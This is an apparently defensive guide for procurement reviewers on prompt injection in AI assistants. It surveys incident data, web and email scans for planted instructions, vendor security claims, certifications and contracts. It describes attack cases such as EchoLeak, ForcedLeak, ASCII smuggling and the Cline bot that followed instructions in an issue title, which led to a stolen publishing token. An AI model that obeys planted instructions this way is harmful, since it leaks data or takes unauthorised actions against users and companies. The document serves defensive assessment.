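Vulnerability databases list product flaws rather than incidents, and they include flaws like EchoLeak that nobody is known to have misused. A flaw normally gets one entry however often attackers have used it, if at all, so the number of entries depends heavily on what researchers looked for and published.

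Votes and incidents match most closely on risks that involve access and permissions. In a press release (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity singles out excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. This supports the questionnaires that give extra weight to an agent's privileges.

The vote and the incident record differ most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, so it rose from ninth to seventh. Some of those incidents may be undetected injections, since an answer manipulated by an injection can look like an ordinary error.

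Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in OWASP's list, the largest drop of any entry. But OWASP also widened the entry to include terminals and programming tools that act on control codes in model output, and chat windows that automatically load outside resources, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. The ranking is relative, and Invicti attributes the drop to other risks being more urgent. The lower rank is not a good reason to drop review questions about image loading.

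### How databases record these flaws

A CVE number identifies a single flaw, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, sorts flaws by type. Prompt injection has its own class, CWE-1427, titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". CWE-1426 covers failure to validate a generative model's output.

A reviewer who searches for entries in these classes will miss many relevant flaws, because several classes may fit a flaw and whoever files the entry chooses one. For instance, Microsoft filed SearchLeak as command injection. If planted text makes a model write a script that runs in a colleague's browser, the flaw could reasonably go under CWE-1427, CWE-1426 or the much older class for cross-site scripting.

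Flaws in hosted services can leave even less of a public record. Customers who install software themselves need a public entry to know which versions to replace, but a vendor that repairs its own servers has less reason to publish anything. ForcedLeak, for example, has no CVE number. Vendors host many AI assistants themselves, so public databases probably undercount flaws in the products that security reviews cover.

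An appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps the list's ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including CWE and the AI Controls Matrix. A reviewer who finds an old flaw can use the appendix to look up which controls to ask about.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Searches of the live web avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone filing a report. In the most thorough, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, a project that regularly copies a large part of the public web. They found 27,860 matches for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Two reviewers then reviewed the matches, grouping near-identical ones, and discarded tutorials, news stories and code samples that only discussed the attack.

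That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages at 285 sites, or about 8 pages in every million. The true number is higher by an unknown amount. The search could miss instructions in other languages, in disguised text or in wording nobody had seen before. It would also miss a site that shows its instructions only to AI agents.

The researchers then used two services that scan internet servers directly, which brought the collection to 15,387 instructions at 2,042 sites. The table shows the instructions' main aims, and one instruction can count under several.

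| Aim | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Keep AI from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a business, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 | 24 |
| Reveal secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Most of the recorded instructions reflect friction between website owners and the programs that copy their pages. In the Common Crawl part of the collection, site operators had put about 81 percent of the instructions on their own sites. Attempts at data theft are extremely rare. Promotional instructions matter more to a purchasing department, especially if its supplier assistant looks up bidders on the web.

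About 87 percent of the instructions were invisible to someone viewing the page. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Many applications probably discard the headers before passing the page to the model, in which case the instructions in them can't work.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6 percent), including six in which they also warned about it. The rate was 3.9 percent when the model received plain text, which removes the formatting that shows the instruction was hidden, and 0.2 percent when it received the full server response. The low rate for full responses is partly an artefact, because about a quarter of those runs failed, typically when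 the page was too long for the model.

These models had no tools and only wrote summaries, so the experiment measures whether they followed real-world instructions and doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

Google's threat intelligence teams also searched Common Crawl for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. One site contained instructions meant to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. Attempts to steal data or delete files were few and crude, and Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

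Google reports a 32 percent rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no counts. Khodayari and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained planted instructions at that time. Both findings can be true, since most planted instructions are harmless and a small malicious group could be growing among them.

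*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the most clearly criminal attempts. One scam page for "military glasses" contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advertising checker approve it. Other sites tried to get agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 calls injection "actively weaponized", which is fair if it means that criminals are trying it. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against an advertising checker in use.

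Unit 42's individual cases are more useful than its percentages for each aim. It does not report how many pages the percentages are based on, and its text and chart differ on one figure.

Forcepoint, another security company, describes ten cases in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, including financial fraud and theft of access keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint's researchers think shared wording across several sites points to "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues found much more sharing, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of their collection. But the most common template is only a request for random numbers. People copying a joke or a ready-made snippet would produce the same pattern, so shared wording is weak evidence of organised crime.

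### Hidden text in email

Email matters more than the web for most office assistants, but outsiders can't search it. Microsoft can, because it filters mail for many companies. Microsoft (2026) describes a search for "ASCII smuggling", a way of hiding text with characters that most screens don't display. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a largely obsolete block of invisible copies of ordinary letters, which a model may still be able to read.

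The first version of the search flagged every email with a character from this block. It kept catching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded them, most remaining hits came from email security systems and from researchers testing the technique.

On February 9, 2026, the daily count jumped from about 21,000 messages to more than 1.3 million. The messages were ordinary phishing about business loans, although the spike looked like a huge wave of prompt injection. The senders had inserted an invisible character into words such as "funding" to evade filters that searched for those words. Microsoft found no instructions to an AI in the messages it sampled. Reporting the raw count as "injection attempts" would have overstated the total by millions, and a vendor's count of blocked attacks may be inflated in the same way.

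The hunt covers only one hiding method and would miss an email in ordinary business language, like EchoLeak's, so it can't show that injection by email is rare. Steve Wilson, who leads the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that criminals discuss and sell tools for indirect injection, but that he had seen no evidence of routine, large-scale use in email.

Wilson also suggests searching for hidden text instead of trying to recognise malicious instructions. In a Forcepoint laboratory test, a summarising program received 1,009 characters from an email that displayed only 537. The summaries contained only information from the hidden part. The manufacturer could measure how often such differences occur in its own incoming mail, provided someone reads a sample of the hits before counting them.

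### Cline: a stolen credential and an unauthorised release

The best-documented use of prompt injection against a company without its permission involves Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. On February 17, 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry where developers download software. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the intruder used a stolen publishing token, which permits new releases. The package was otherwise unchanged, but for about eight hours it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the computers of those who downloaded it.

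Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) trace the theft to an AI bot that sorted incoming problem reports. The attack went roughly like this:

1. An outsider submitted a report with instructions in its title.
2. The bot read the title and followed the instructions.
3. The attacker tampered with the cache, a store of files that Cline's automated jobs reuse, and so reached the job that held the publishing token.
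4. The attacker copied the token and later used it to publish the release.

The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the weakness on February 9, after testing it on a copy of Cline's project. But *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* dates the token's theft to January 27, and the token still worked three weeks later. When a vendor says it has fixed an injection flaw, a reviewer should ask whether the vendor also replaced every credential the agent could have exposed.

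The harm seems to have been limited. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes the evidence as more consistent with a security researcher's demonstration than with a malicious campaign. But Cline's customers had not agreed to a demonstration, and the same access could have delivered real malware. The case shows that text from an outsider, read by a company's agent, can lead to unwanted software on customers' machines, though it doesn't show that criminals are profiting from this.

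### Why there are so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the low counts to defenders stopping most attacks. This is plausible for crude attacks. In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, closed commercial models followed the planted instruction in only 5 of 800 runs. It is less convincing for skilled attackers, because researchers got data out of Copilot, a heavily defended product, in both 2025 and 2026. Low counts also don't support Invicti's stronger claim that they "mean the defenses are working", because they would be just as low if hardly anyone attacked.

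Victims may also fail to notice or report attacks. A company that gives a contract to the wrong supplier, for example, may never learn that an attack influenced its choice. IBM's 2026 study of data breaches lists prompt injection among the most expensive types of security incident involving companies' AI systems. This suggests that some companies know of losses that no public account describes, although those companies may define "prompt injection" differently.

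Prompt injection can also be hard to find in databases that file cases by their consequences. The title of the public advisory on Cline refers to an unauthorised release, and a headline collected by the AI Incident Database describes the case as a suspected cache poisoning attack. Neither mentions prompt injection. Microsoft says in a customer notice that its email protection will classify prompt injection emails as "High Confidence Phish" and record how it detected them in a separate field. A company that counts only the main label would include these emails in its phishing total. OWASP's categories create a similar problem because one attack can begin as prompt injection and end as sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency.

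Finally, attackers may have easier methods than prompt injection. Software flaws were the starting point for 31 percent of breaches, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Google argues that criminals weigh costs against benefits and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper. The loan phishing fits the argument. Its senders used a trick made famous by prompt injection research, but they aimed it at spam filters and human readers.

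The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If defences are holding back a large number of attacks, a buyer that relaxes them will soon suffer. If attackers are mostly busy elsewhere, weak products have been lucky, and their clean records will be a poor guide once attackers become interested. Different data would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Data that would support it |
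|---|---|
| Defences stop the attacks | Vendors' logs show many serious attempts and few successes, and poorly defended products suffer more |
| Victims don't notice or report | Searches of old logs, or decoy files, reveal thefts that nobody had reported |
| Databases file cases by consequence | A second reading finds injection behind cases filed as leaks, phishing or errors |
| Attackers prefer other methods | Serious attempts are rare even against poorly defended products |

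The Cline case shows that misfiling happens, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains. Low interest among attackers probably explains a good part of the rest, because the web searches found so few serious attempts even though planting a sentence takes almost no effort. That conclusion is tentative, since the searches relied on known phrases, which a careful attacker would have avoided.

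The easiest test would be to reread a sample of OWASP's 6,639 classified records and note how each attack began and what it caused. The manufacturer could also run a small test of its own by adding a false price list, containing a contact address that appears nowhere else, to the files the supplier assistant searches. If a stranger writes to that address, someone has taken the file, though the manufacturer would still have to find out whether it left through the assistant.

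## Vendor documents: what they say and what they establish

Public records rarely cover the product a company wants to buy, so a reviewer relies mostly on the vendor's documents. The vendor has an interest in making the product look good, but its documents are still useful where the buyer can check a claim or someone outside the vendor has checked it.

| Document | Usual author | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
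|---|---|---|---|
| Completed questionnaire | The vendor's security or sales staff | What the vendor claimed, and when | Whether the claim is true |
| Security page or white paper | The vendor | Which controls the vendor says it has | How well they work |
| Data-flow diagram | The vendor's engineers | Where data should go | Routes the engineers overlooked |
| Penetration-test or red-team summary | Hired testers or the vendor's own | What they tried and found in one version | Other attacks and later versions |
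| System card | The model developer | How the model did in certain tests | How the vendor's product behaves |
| Certificate | An outside auditor or certification body | That the vendor met a standard within a stated scope | Anything outside that scope |
| Incident notice | The vendor | That a flaw existed, and the vendor's account of the fix | Flaws nobody has found |
| Contract | Both sides' lawyers | Who must act, and who pays | Whether the product is secure |

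### Completed questionnaires

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025), either side may have completed an AI-CAIQ, so a reviewer who receives one should find out who filled it in.

Getting a copy can take some effort. When Vodila asked on the user forum for a HECVAT covering Atlassian's AI features, another member suggested trying the account manager and Atlassian's online Trust Center, and guessed that Atlassian "should have dedicated documentation ready".

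Sneider (2026), in *When a Customer Sends You an AI Questionnaire*, warns vendors that deadlines push sales leaders to tick every "yes", and that each overstated "yes" becomes a contract representation the vendor can't back up. If a policy or plan doesn't exist yet, Sneider recommends writing "in development" with an expected date. A reviewer should welcome an answer like that, because a vendor that admits to some gaps is more believable when it says yes elsewhere.

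### Microsoft on Copilot

Microsoft's documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot describes four protections against indirect injection. Classifiers look for planted instructions. A person must start or approve privileged actions and any action that could change or send out content, such as sending an email. Microsoft has removed "unnecessary" ways for data to leave. An attacker can reach only what the user could already open.

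The access limit is the easiest of these to rely on, because it works even if the attack goes undetected. A customer can also check it by signing in as a purchaser and searching for the salary files. But if half the company can open those files, so can an attacker who plants text in an email to any of those people. Microsoft therefore gives administrators a long list of tasks, including restricting SharePoint sites, labelling sensitive files and deleting old data.

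The other protections have gaps that published attacks have exposed. Microsoft explains in a product announcement that Copilot ignores planted instructions once it detects them. This does not stop undetected attacks. Approval for outgoing email didn't help in EchoLeak, because the browser sent the data out by loading an image. Microsoft staff also have to decide which routes for sending data out are unnecessary, and the ReLeak attacks used three that were still open in 2026.

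The documentation gives no attack success rates, but it cites an outside test. Microsoft hired Casaba Security to test nine Copilot implementations for the OWASP risks and for ordinary flaws in the supporting infrastructure, and says it resolved the findings. The page doesn't give the date of the test, the names of the nine implementations or the number of flaws Casaba found. Customers can download the assessment report from Microsoft's Service Trust Portal. A reviewer should check the report to see when the test took place, whether the testers planted text in emails, and whether they retested after the fixes.

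According to the page, Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for up to 180 days for standard customers and up to a year for premium ones, with longer retention available as an option. When EchoLeak became public on June 11, 2025, a standard customer could therefore look for misuse only as far back as mid-December 2024, a few weeks before Aim reported the flaw.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) compares two ways to keep hostile email away from Copilot: a filter that stops such messages before they reach the mailbox, and a data-loss-prevention rule that stops Copilot from using external email. The rule also covers messages that have already arrived, and it works for customers without the more expensive Defender licence. But for a purchasing department, it would also remove suppliers' emails from Copilot's answers. For either control,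 the relevant evidence is the manufacturer's own licence and settings.

### Google on Gemini in Workspace

Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google combines fixed rules with trained filters, and also trains the Gemini model to ignore planted instructions. The fixed rules include asking the user to confirm actions, cleaning web addresses, and restricting how tools are chained together. Google can change these rules quickly when a new attack appears, without first retraining a model.

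Gavish describes a good way of testing these defences. Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of them. It keeps some variants out of the training data, runs simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs, and compares the results with and without each defence. This shows how much each defence contributes, but it is less informative about new kinds of attack because the variants are all based on known ones.

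The post contains no results from these tests. Gavish reports that training reduced the success rate of attacks but doesn't say by how much. The only percentage in the post is a 75 percent boost in generating synthetic data, which measures how much test material Google produces rather than how many attacks get through. A customer could reasonably ask for the before-and-after figures for Gmail, because Google evidently has them.

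Google's help page for users says that when Gemini detects malicious content, it may exclude that content and answer from the rest, or decline to use any of the user's content. A purchaser who asks for a comparison of three bids could therefore get a comparison of two. Google says Gemini warns the user, so the manufacturer should make sure that purchasers know what the warning means. The page also advises caution with files from unknown senders, which is hard to follow for people whose job is to read bids from new suppliers.

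### OpenAI on Lockdown Mode

OpenAI is the most direct of these vendors about what its protection can't do. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT, switches off or limits features that connect to the outside world. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing is limited to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Agent Mode is unavailable. These restrictions apply however an attacker words the planted text.

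OpenAI's help article *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". Connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques could still let data out. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer, so Lockdown Mode would not protect the bracket contract from a manipulated bid.

The announcement includes a diagram of ChatGPT inside a secure boundary with an attacker outside. The diagram's text description lists browsing, file downloads and web access through Canvas, a workspace for documents and code. It omits connected apps, which OpenAI names as a remaining risk in the help article. In company workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app, and administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. A reviewer should compare any vendor's diagram with the list of tools the product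 can call.

In its guidance on rating apps, OpenAI also advises administrators against any action that changes something outside ChatGPT if an attacker might see the effect, even in a trusted app. By that rule, the supplier assistant's emails to bidders would be high-risk, since the recipient might be the attacker. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, but the app can still supply the data an attacker wants.

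OpenAI's *Security & privacy* covers encryption, audits, certificates and a bug bounty, but doesn't mention prompt injection. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* mentions red-team assessments by independent third parties, but they concern OpenAI's infrastructure. Testers could find the servers well protected without ever testing how the model handles instructions planted in a document.

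### Salesforce on Agentforce

Salesforce offers customers a white paper on the security of Agentforce and its other generative AI. It is listed as a "summary overview" dated June 9, 2025, seven weeks before Noma reported ForcedLeak. Reviewers who receive this version need a newer document to learn about the trusted web addresses that Salesforce began enforcing that September.

Much of Salesforce's documentation concerns the Einstein Trust Layer, which handles the traffic between its agents and outside models. Härtfelder, in *Salesforce*, writes that the layer removes personal data before the model receives a prompt, checks the model's responses for toxic content and injection attempts, and logs each step. Removing personal data protects privacy but doesn't stop a planted instruction from working. The response check happens after the model has processed that instruction, so it has to detect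 the result of the attack in the response.

The name of a control can also leave out important conditions. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* reports that Salesforce's injection detection is a beta setting with its own terms, under which Salesforce "appears to train AI on customer data". In *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer*, Salesforce promises that customer data never trains "outside models". Both statements could be true if Salesforce trains only its own models. Before turning on the detection, a customer should get a written answer from Salesforce about whether it will train models on the customer's data.

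Customers also have to configure some limits themselves. Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns* describes how a customer's administrator sets an agent's boundaries by writing instructions for it. These instructions help with everyday behaviour, but the model may not follow them, as with any system prompt. The list of trusted addresses is a stronger limit because software blocks links to any other domain, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. But administrators add domains to that list, and ForcedLeak worked because a domain on it had expired. The customer should periodically check who owns each listed domain.

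### Splunk's answer to the OWASP list

Splunk makes software for searching computer logs. Its LogServ App includes an AI assistant that investigates logs by running searches. Splunk's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2025) Compliance* covers each of the ten OWASP risks for customers' security teams. Splunk marks nine of them "Mitigated" and the other, on document stores for retrieval, "Not applicable" because the assistant doesn't use one.

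The page is unusually specific, and it describes some strong controls that don't depend on spotting malicious wording. By default, the model receives only the number of results and the time a search took, so an attacker who can write to the logs can't get text to the model through those results. If an administrator opts in, the model also receives the most common values in each column, normally ten at most, each cut to 40 characters. A separate check blocks model-written searches that would delete data, send email or run scripts.

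Splunk's claim that the attack surface for planted text is "near-zero" is weaker. It relies on markers around the log data and a filter that looks for forged role labels and well-known attack phrases. A short remark in ordinary business language would match neither. Splunk doesn't report how many attacks were tried or stopped. It says its automated build process exercises the controls, which is good evidence that the code runs but doesn't show how often a model follows instructions that get past the filter.

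"Mitigated" also covers different kinds of protection. When a user's prompt looks like a jailbreak, the software records it but doesn't block it. For misinformation, the measures include a footer telling users to verify the answer. Splunk also writes that its compiler keeps all search result values out of the data sent to the model provider, but the opt-in setting sends such values. They pass through a summary function that a developer chooses, so a reviewer needs to see what that function lets through.

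The most important fact, given near the top of the page, is that version 0.0.5 disables the part that uses an LLM, pending Splunk's internal review. Splunk adds that "nothing on this page changes" when a later version turns that part back on. So it marked the risks "Mitigated" before its own reviewers had finished. Splunk deserves credit for disclosing this, but a customer should ask for the outcome of the review before relying on the table.

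### Anthropic's system card

The model developer's system card usually has the figures that security pages leave out. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers prompt injection in coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself, but the injection tests include an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios based on attacks from public competitions.

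The tool-use results are probably the closest match for the supplier assistant, and a vendor that quotes the browser figure instead may be giving a much lower attack success rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios but succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark.

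The tested system may also differ from the one a vendor licenses. According to Anthropic, when a safety classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may respond instead of Fable 5.1, and the injection tests reflect this. Many of Anthropic's own products also check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The supplier assistant isn't one of those products, so its vendor has to say which of these safeguards Anthropic provides and which the vendor had to build. The vendor also has to name the exact model version, because Fable 5.2 has already been released.

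Anthropic warns that an agent is exposed if it has access to private data and can also act for the user. The supplier assistant meets both conditions. Anthropic doesn't suggest that a robust model is enough to remove the risk.

| Vendor | Controls named | Results given | Remaining risk admitted | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Classifiers, approval, user permissions | An outside test, without its findings | An attacker can reach the user's data | File permissions, labels, old data |
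| Google | Fixed rules, filters, model training | Fewer successful attacks, without a figure | No permanent solution | Caution with unknown senders |
| OpenAI (Lockdown Mode) | Disabled network features | None | Data theft and wrong answers remain possible | Choice of apps and actions |
| Salesforce | Masking, response checks, trusted addresses | None | Detection is in beta, according to PromptArmor | Agent instructions, list of domains |
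| Splunk | Little data sent, filters, blocked commands | "Near-zero" exposure, without a figure | LLM features await internal review | Checking the model provider's terms |
| Anthropic (system card) | Model training, checks on tool results and calls | Attack success rates | Agents with private data and tools are exposed | Safeguards in products built on the model |

OpenAI and Google disclose more about limits than about numbers, while Splunk gives the most detail on mechanisms. A reviewer who rewarded the most confident wording would rank Splunk first for using the word "Mitigated" and mark OpenAI down for disclosing limits.

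### What certificates test

Vendors often answer a question about injection by listing certificates. Anthropic, for instance, holds ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certifications and SOC 2 reports, and customers can request copies through its Trust Portal. None of the three is mainly a test of whether a model follows planted instructions.

**ISO/IEC 42001** sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An auditor looks for evidence that the organisation has such a system and keeps improving it. A company could have an excellent risk assessment procedure, accept the risk of prompt injection through PDFs, and keep its certificate. The certificate covers only the organisation named on it. If the supplier assistant's vendor attaches its model provider's certificate, the reviewer learns nothing about the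 vendor's own management of AI.

**CSA STAR for AI** has two levels. Level 1 requires a vendor to submit a self-assessment to a public registry, and Level 2 requires an outside audit (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). On its security page, OpenAI says that the registry has "evaluated" its business products for cloud security at Level 1, but the badge on the same page reads "Self-Assessment". The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows Level 2 and names ISO/IEC 42001, so the outside audit was of a management system.

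**HITRUST's AI security assessment** is closer to what a reviewer checking for prompt injection wants. HITRUST, a certification body, has up to 44 AI requirements covering 13 threats, including prompt injection. The requirements include input filtering, output encoding, minimal privileges for the model, and security evaluations such as red teaming. The assessment is an addition to one of HITRUST's general security assessments. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the general assessment, and a vendor can add several tools in two years.

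Only companies that deploy an AI system can get this certificate, but they don't need to have trained the model. In one of HITRUST's examples, a software vendor builds a customer-satisfaction tool on an OpenAI model and would probably "inherit" some controls from OpenAI, such as security for the training data. The reviewer should therefore ask for the list of requirements that applied, showing which ones the vendor met itself. It is sensible for a vendor to inherit all the controls on the model but be assessed on its own filtering and privileges.

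**AIUC-1** is a certification standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Bregkou compared its Q2 2026 version with the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix and found that it fully covered 70, partly covered 73 and didn't cover 104. Of the 104 missing controls, 97 are no cause for concern because they deal with matters such as buildings and staff, which AIUC-1 leaves by design to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. The other seven are specific to AI, and one of them is AIS-15, the control on separating instructions from data. A certificate against that version therefore doesn't show whether a vendor meets AIS-15.

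This doesn't mean that AIUC-1 ignores prompt injection. Bregkou reports strong coverage of application security and no complete gaps in threat and vulnerability management. The Cloud Security Alliance also has an interest in showing that its own matrix adds something. But the gap is specific enough for a buyer to check. A later version may have closed it, so the reviewer should ask which version the auditor used.

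Dates matter for audit reports too. OpenAI's 2025 SOC 2 report covered January 1 to June 30 of that year, so it can't show whether Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026, works. A newer report is now available, and a reviewer should request it.

### Incident notices and contract terms

A vendor writes its own incident notices, usually with its lawyers' help, and some are too vague to use. In its report on businesses that plant recommendations in assistants' memories, Microsoft says it "continues to deploy mitigations" and that several reported behaviours no longer work. Customers can't tell which behaviours those were or when they stopped. Cline's post-mortem was more useful because it named the stolen credential and said how long the unauthorised release was available. A good notice also explains how the vendor looked for misuse and whether its logs could have shown any.

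The contract determines which notices a buyer receives. In Sneider's model answer, the vendor promises to notify the customer of an AI-related security incident affecting the customer's data, typically within 72 hours of confirmation. The EchoLeak flaw had been open for months, but Microsoft found no affected customers, so a clause like this would not have required it to tell anyone. A buyer that also wants to hear about serious flaws without known victims has to ask for that separately.

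Under the same model answer, the vendor need not notify customers individually of new model versions. This saves the vendor trouble, but the manufacturer should object, because changing the model can greatly alter how often planted text works. The manufacturer could ask for notice whenever the vendor changes the model, adds a tool or connects a new source of outside text.

A contract can't make the assistant safer, but it can determine who pays for losses the assistant causes. Sneider cites a 2025 analysis by TermScout, a contract analysis company, in which 33 percent of AI vendors protected customers against intellectual property claims and 17 percent guaranteed compliance with regulations. Neither promise would help a manufacturer that chose the wrong bracket supplier because of a planted sentence. Sneider also advises vendors not to guarantee that AI output is accurate without professional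 review, so vendors are unlikely to offer that protection unless a buyer asks.

### "Our model provider handles that"

Sneider's suggested answer to a question about prompt injection begins by making the model provider responsible for the defence. Sneider wrote it for companies that use other companies' AI services, and many software vendors say something similar. The full template is better than its opening because it also describes input and output checks, monitoring and incident response, but a vendor in a hurry may copy only the first sentence.

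That sentence is partly right. The vendor of the supplier assistant can't retrain a rented model, and the model's provider can do far more to make it resist planted instructions. The vendor can fairly cite the provider's system card on that point, as long as the vendor names the version and the test.

The application vendor, not the model provider, decides whether the assistant searches with a purchaser's permissions or an administrator's, which documents the search returns, who may receive emails, and whether the chat window loads images from other sites. The buyer makes some of these decisions when it connects mailboxes and files. The fixes for EchoLeak and ForcedLeak were changes to the application, and a vendor that had waited for a better model would have left its customers exposed.

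No provider offers a model that never follows planted text, though such a model would make all these limits unnecessary. A vendor that argues against the limits on these grounds is also relying on a safeguard that it can't inspect and that the provider may change without asking.

### Reading one answer

Suppose the supplier assistant's vendor answers the question about prompt injection like this:

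> We filter all inputs for malicious content and rely on our model provider's built-in safeguards.

This answer establishes that the vendor claims to have a filter and uses another company's model. The claim could matter in a later dispute. The answer doesn't establish what counts as an input, how many attacks the filter misses, or which of the model provider's safeguards apply to this product. It doesn't mention tools, permissions or output, so it covers only the start of an attack. The reviewer could send these follow-up questions.

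| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the filter scan PDFs, emails and retrieved files, including hidden text? | A demonstration with a harmless planted sentence in each |
| How often does it miss attacks and flag clean documents? | Test results with the number and type of documents, and the date |
| Which model version and provider safeguards does the product use? | The provider's system card and the vendor's configuration |
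| What can the assistant read, and with whose permissions? | A list of data sources and a test from an ordinary purchaser's account |
| Who can receive its emails, and what enforces that? | The rule in the software, and a log of a blocked message |
| Can its answers load images, links or code from elsewhere? | The browser policy, the list of approved sites and a test of the chat window |
| Can a planted claim change which bid it recommends? | Results for the same bids with and without the claim |

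The questions on permissions and email deserve the most weight for data theft, because tight restrictions there limit the damage even if the filter and the model both fail. The question about recommendations needs a separate answer, because a supplier's boasts could still sway the assistant's recommendations even if every route for data to leave were blocked.

Suppose the vendor answers most of these but declines to send its test report. It has a reasonable case, because published attack wording can spread quickly, and someone who knows exactly what a filter looks for can word an attack to avoid it. HITRUST's requirements include limiting the release of technical information. The report may also describe flaws that the vendor hasn't finished fixing, or contain another customer's data.

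These are good reasons to keep the report off a public website, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from a buyer who signs a confidentiality agreement. Vendors already share sensitive documents this way, as OpenAI does when it gives customers its SOC 2 report through a portal. The manufacturer needs the version and date, the places where testers planted instructions, the attackers' goals, the number of attempts and successes, and the status of each fix, but not the text of the attacks. The vendor could remove that text and send the rest, or show the full report on a screen without handing over a copy.

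A small manufacturer that lacks the bargaining power to get even that could ask to run its own test during a trial, using harmless instructions and invented prices. A vendor that refuses the summary, the screen-share and the trial is asking the customer to take its word, and it can't justify that as protecting its methods.

The reviewer can now reasonably recommend approval to the head of purchasing if the vendor shows that the filter covers bids and emails, software limits the recipients, the assistant uses each purchaser's permissions, and the chat window has no open route to outside sites. The test results should come from the current version. The head of purchasing should also accept in writing that a bid may still influence the assistant's recommendation, and have someone read the original bids for contracts above a set value.

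If the vendor can't show how well its filter works but lets the manufacturer switch features off, the manufacturer can buy the product and restrict it. It could turn off outgoing email, disconnect the price history and block outside images, leaving an assistant that summarises bids and finds delivery dates. An attacker would have much less to steal, but could still steer the summaries, so purchasers shouldn't let the assistant rank suppliers until the vendor has produced a test of whether its summaries can be steered.

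The manufacturer should refuse if the vendor can't say what the assistant can access, or if the product requires both the price history and unrestricted email and the vendor won't provide evidence for either. It should also refuse if a test contradicts a written answer and the vendor can't convincingly explain why. An assistant that compares three bracket bids saves a purchaser perhaps an hour, which doesn't justify giving every bidder a possible route to the company's prices.
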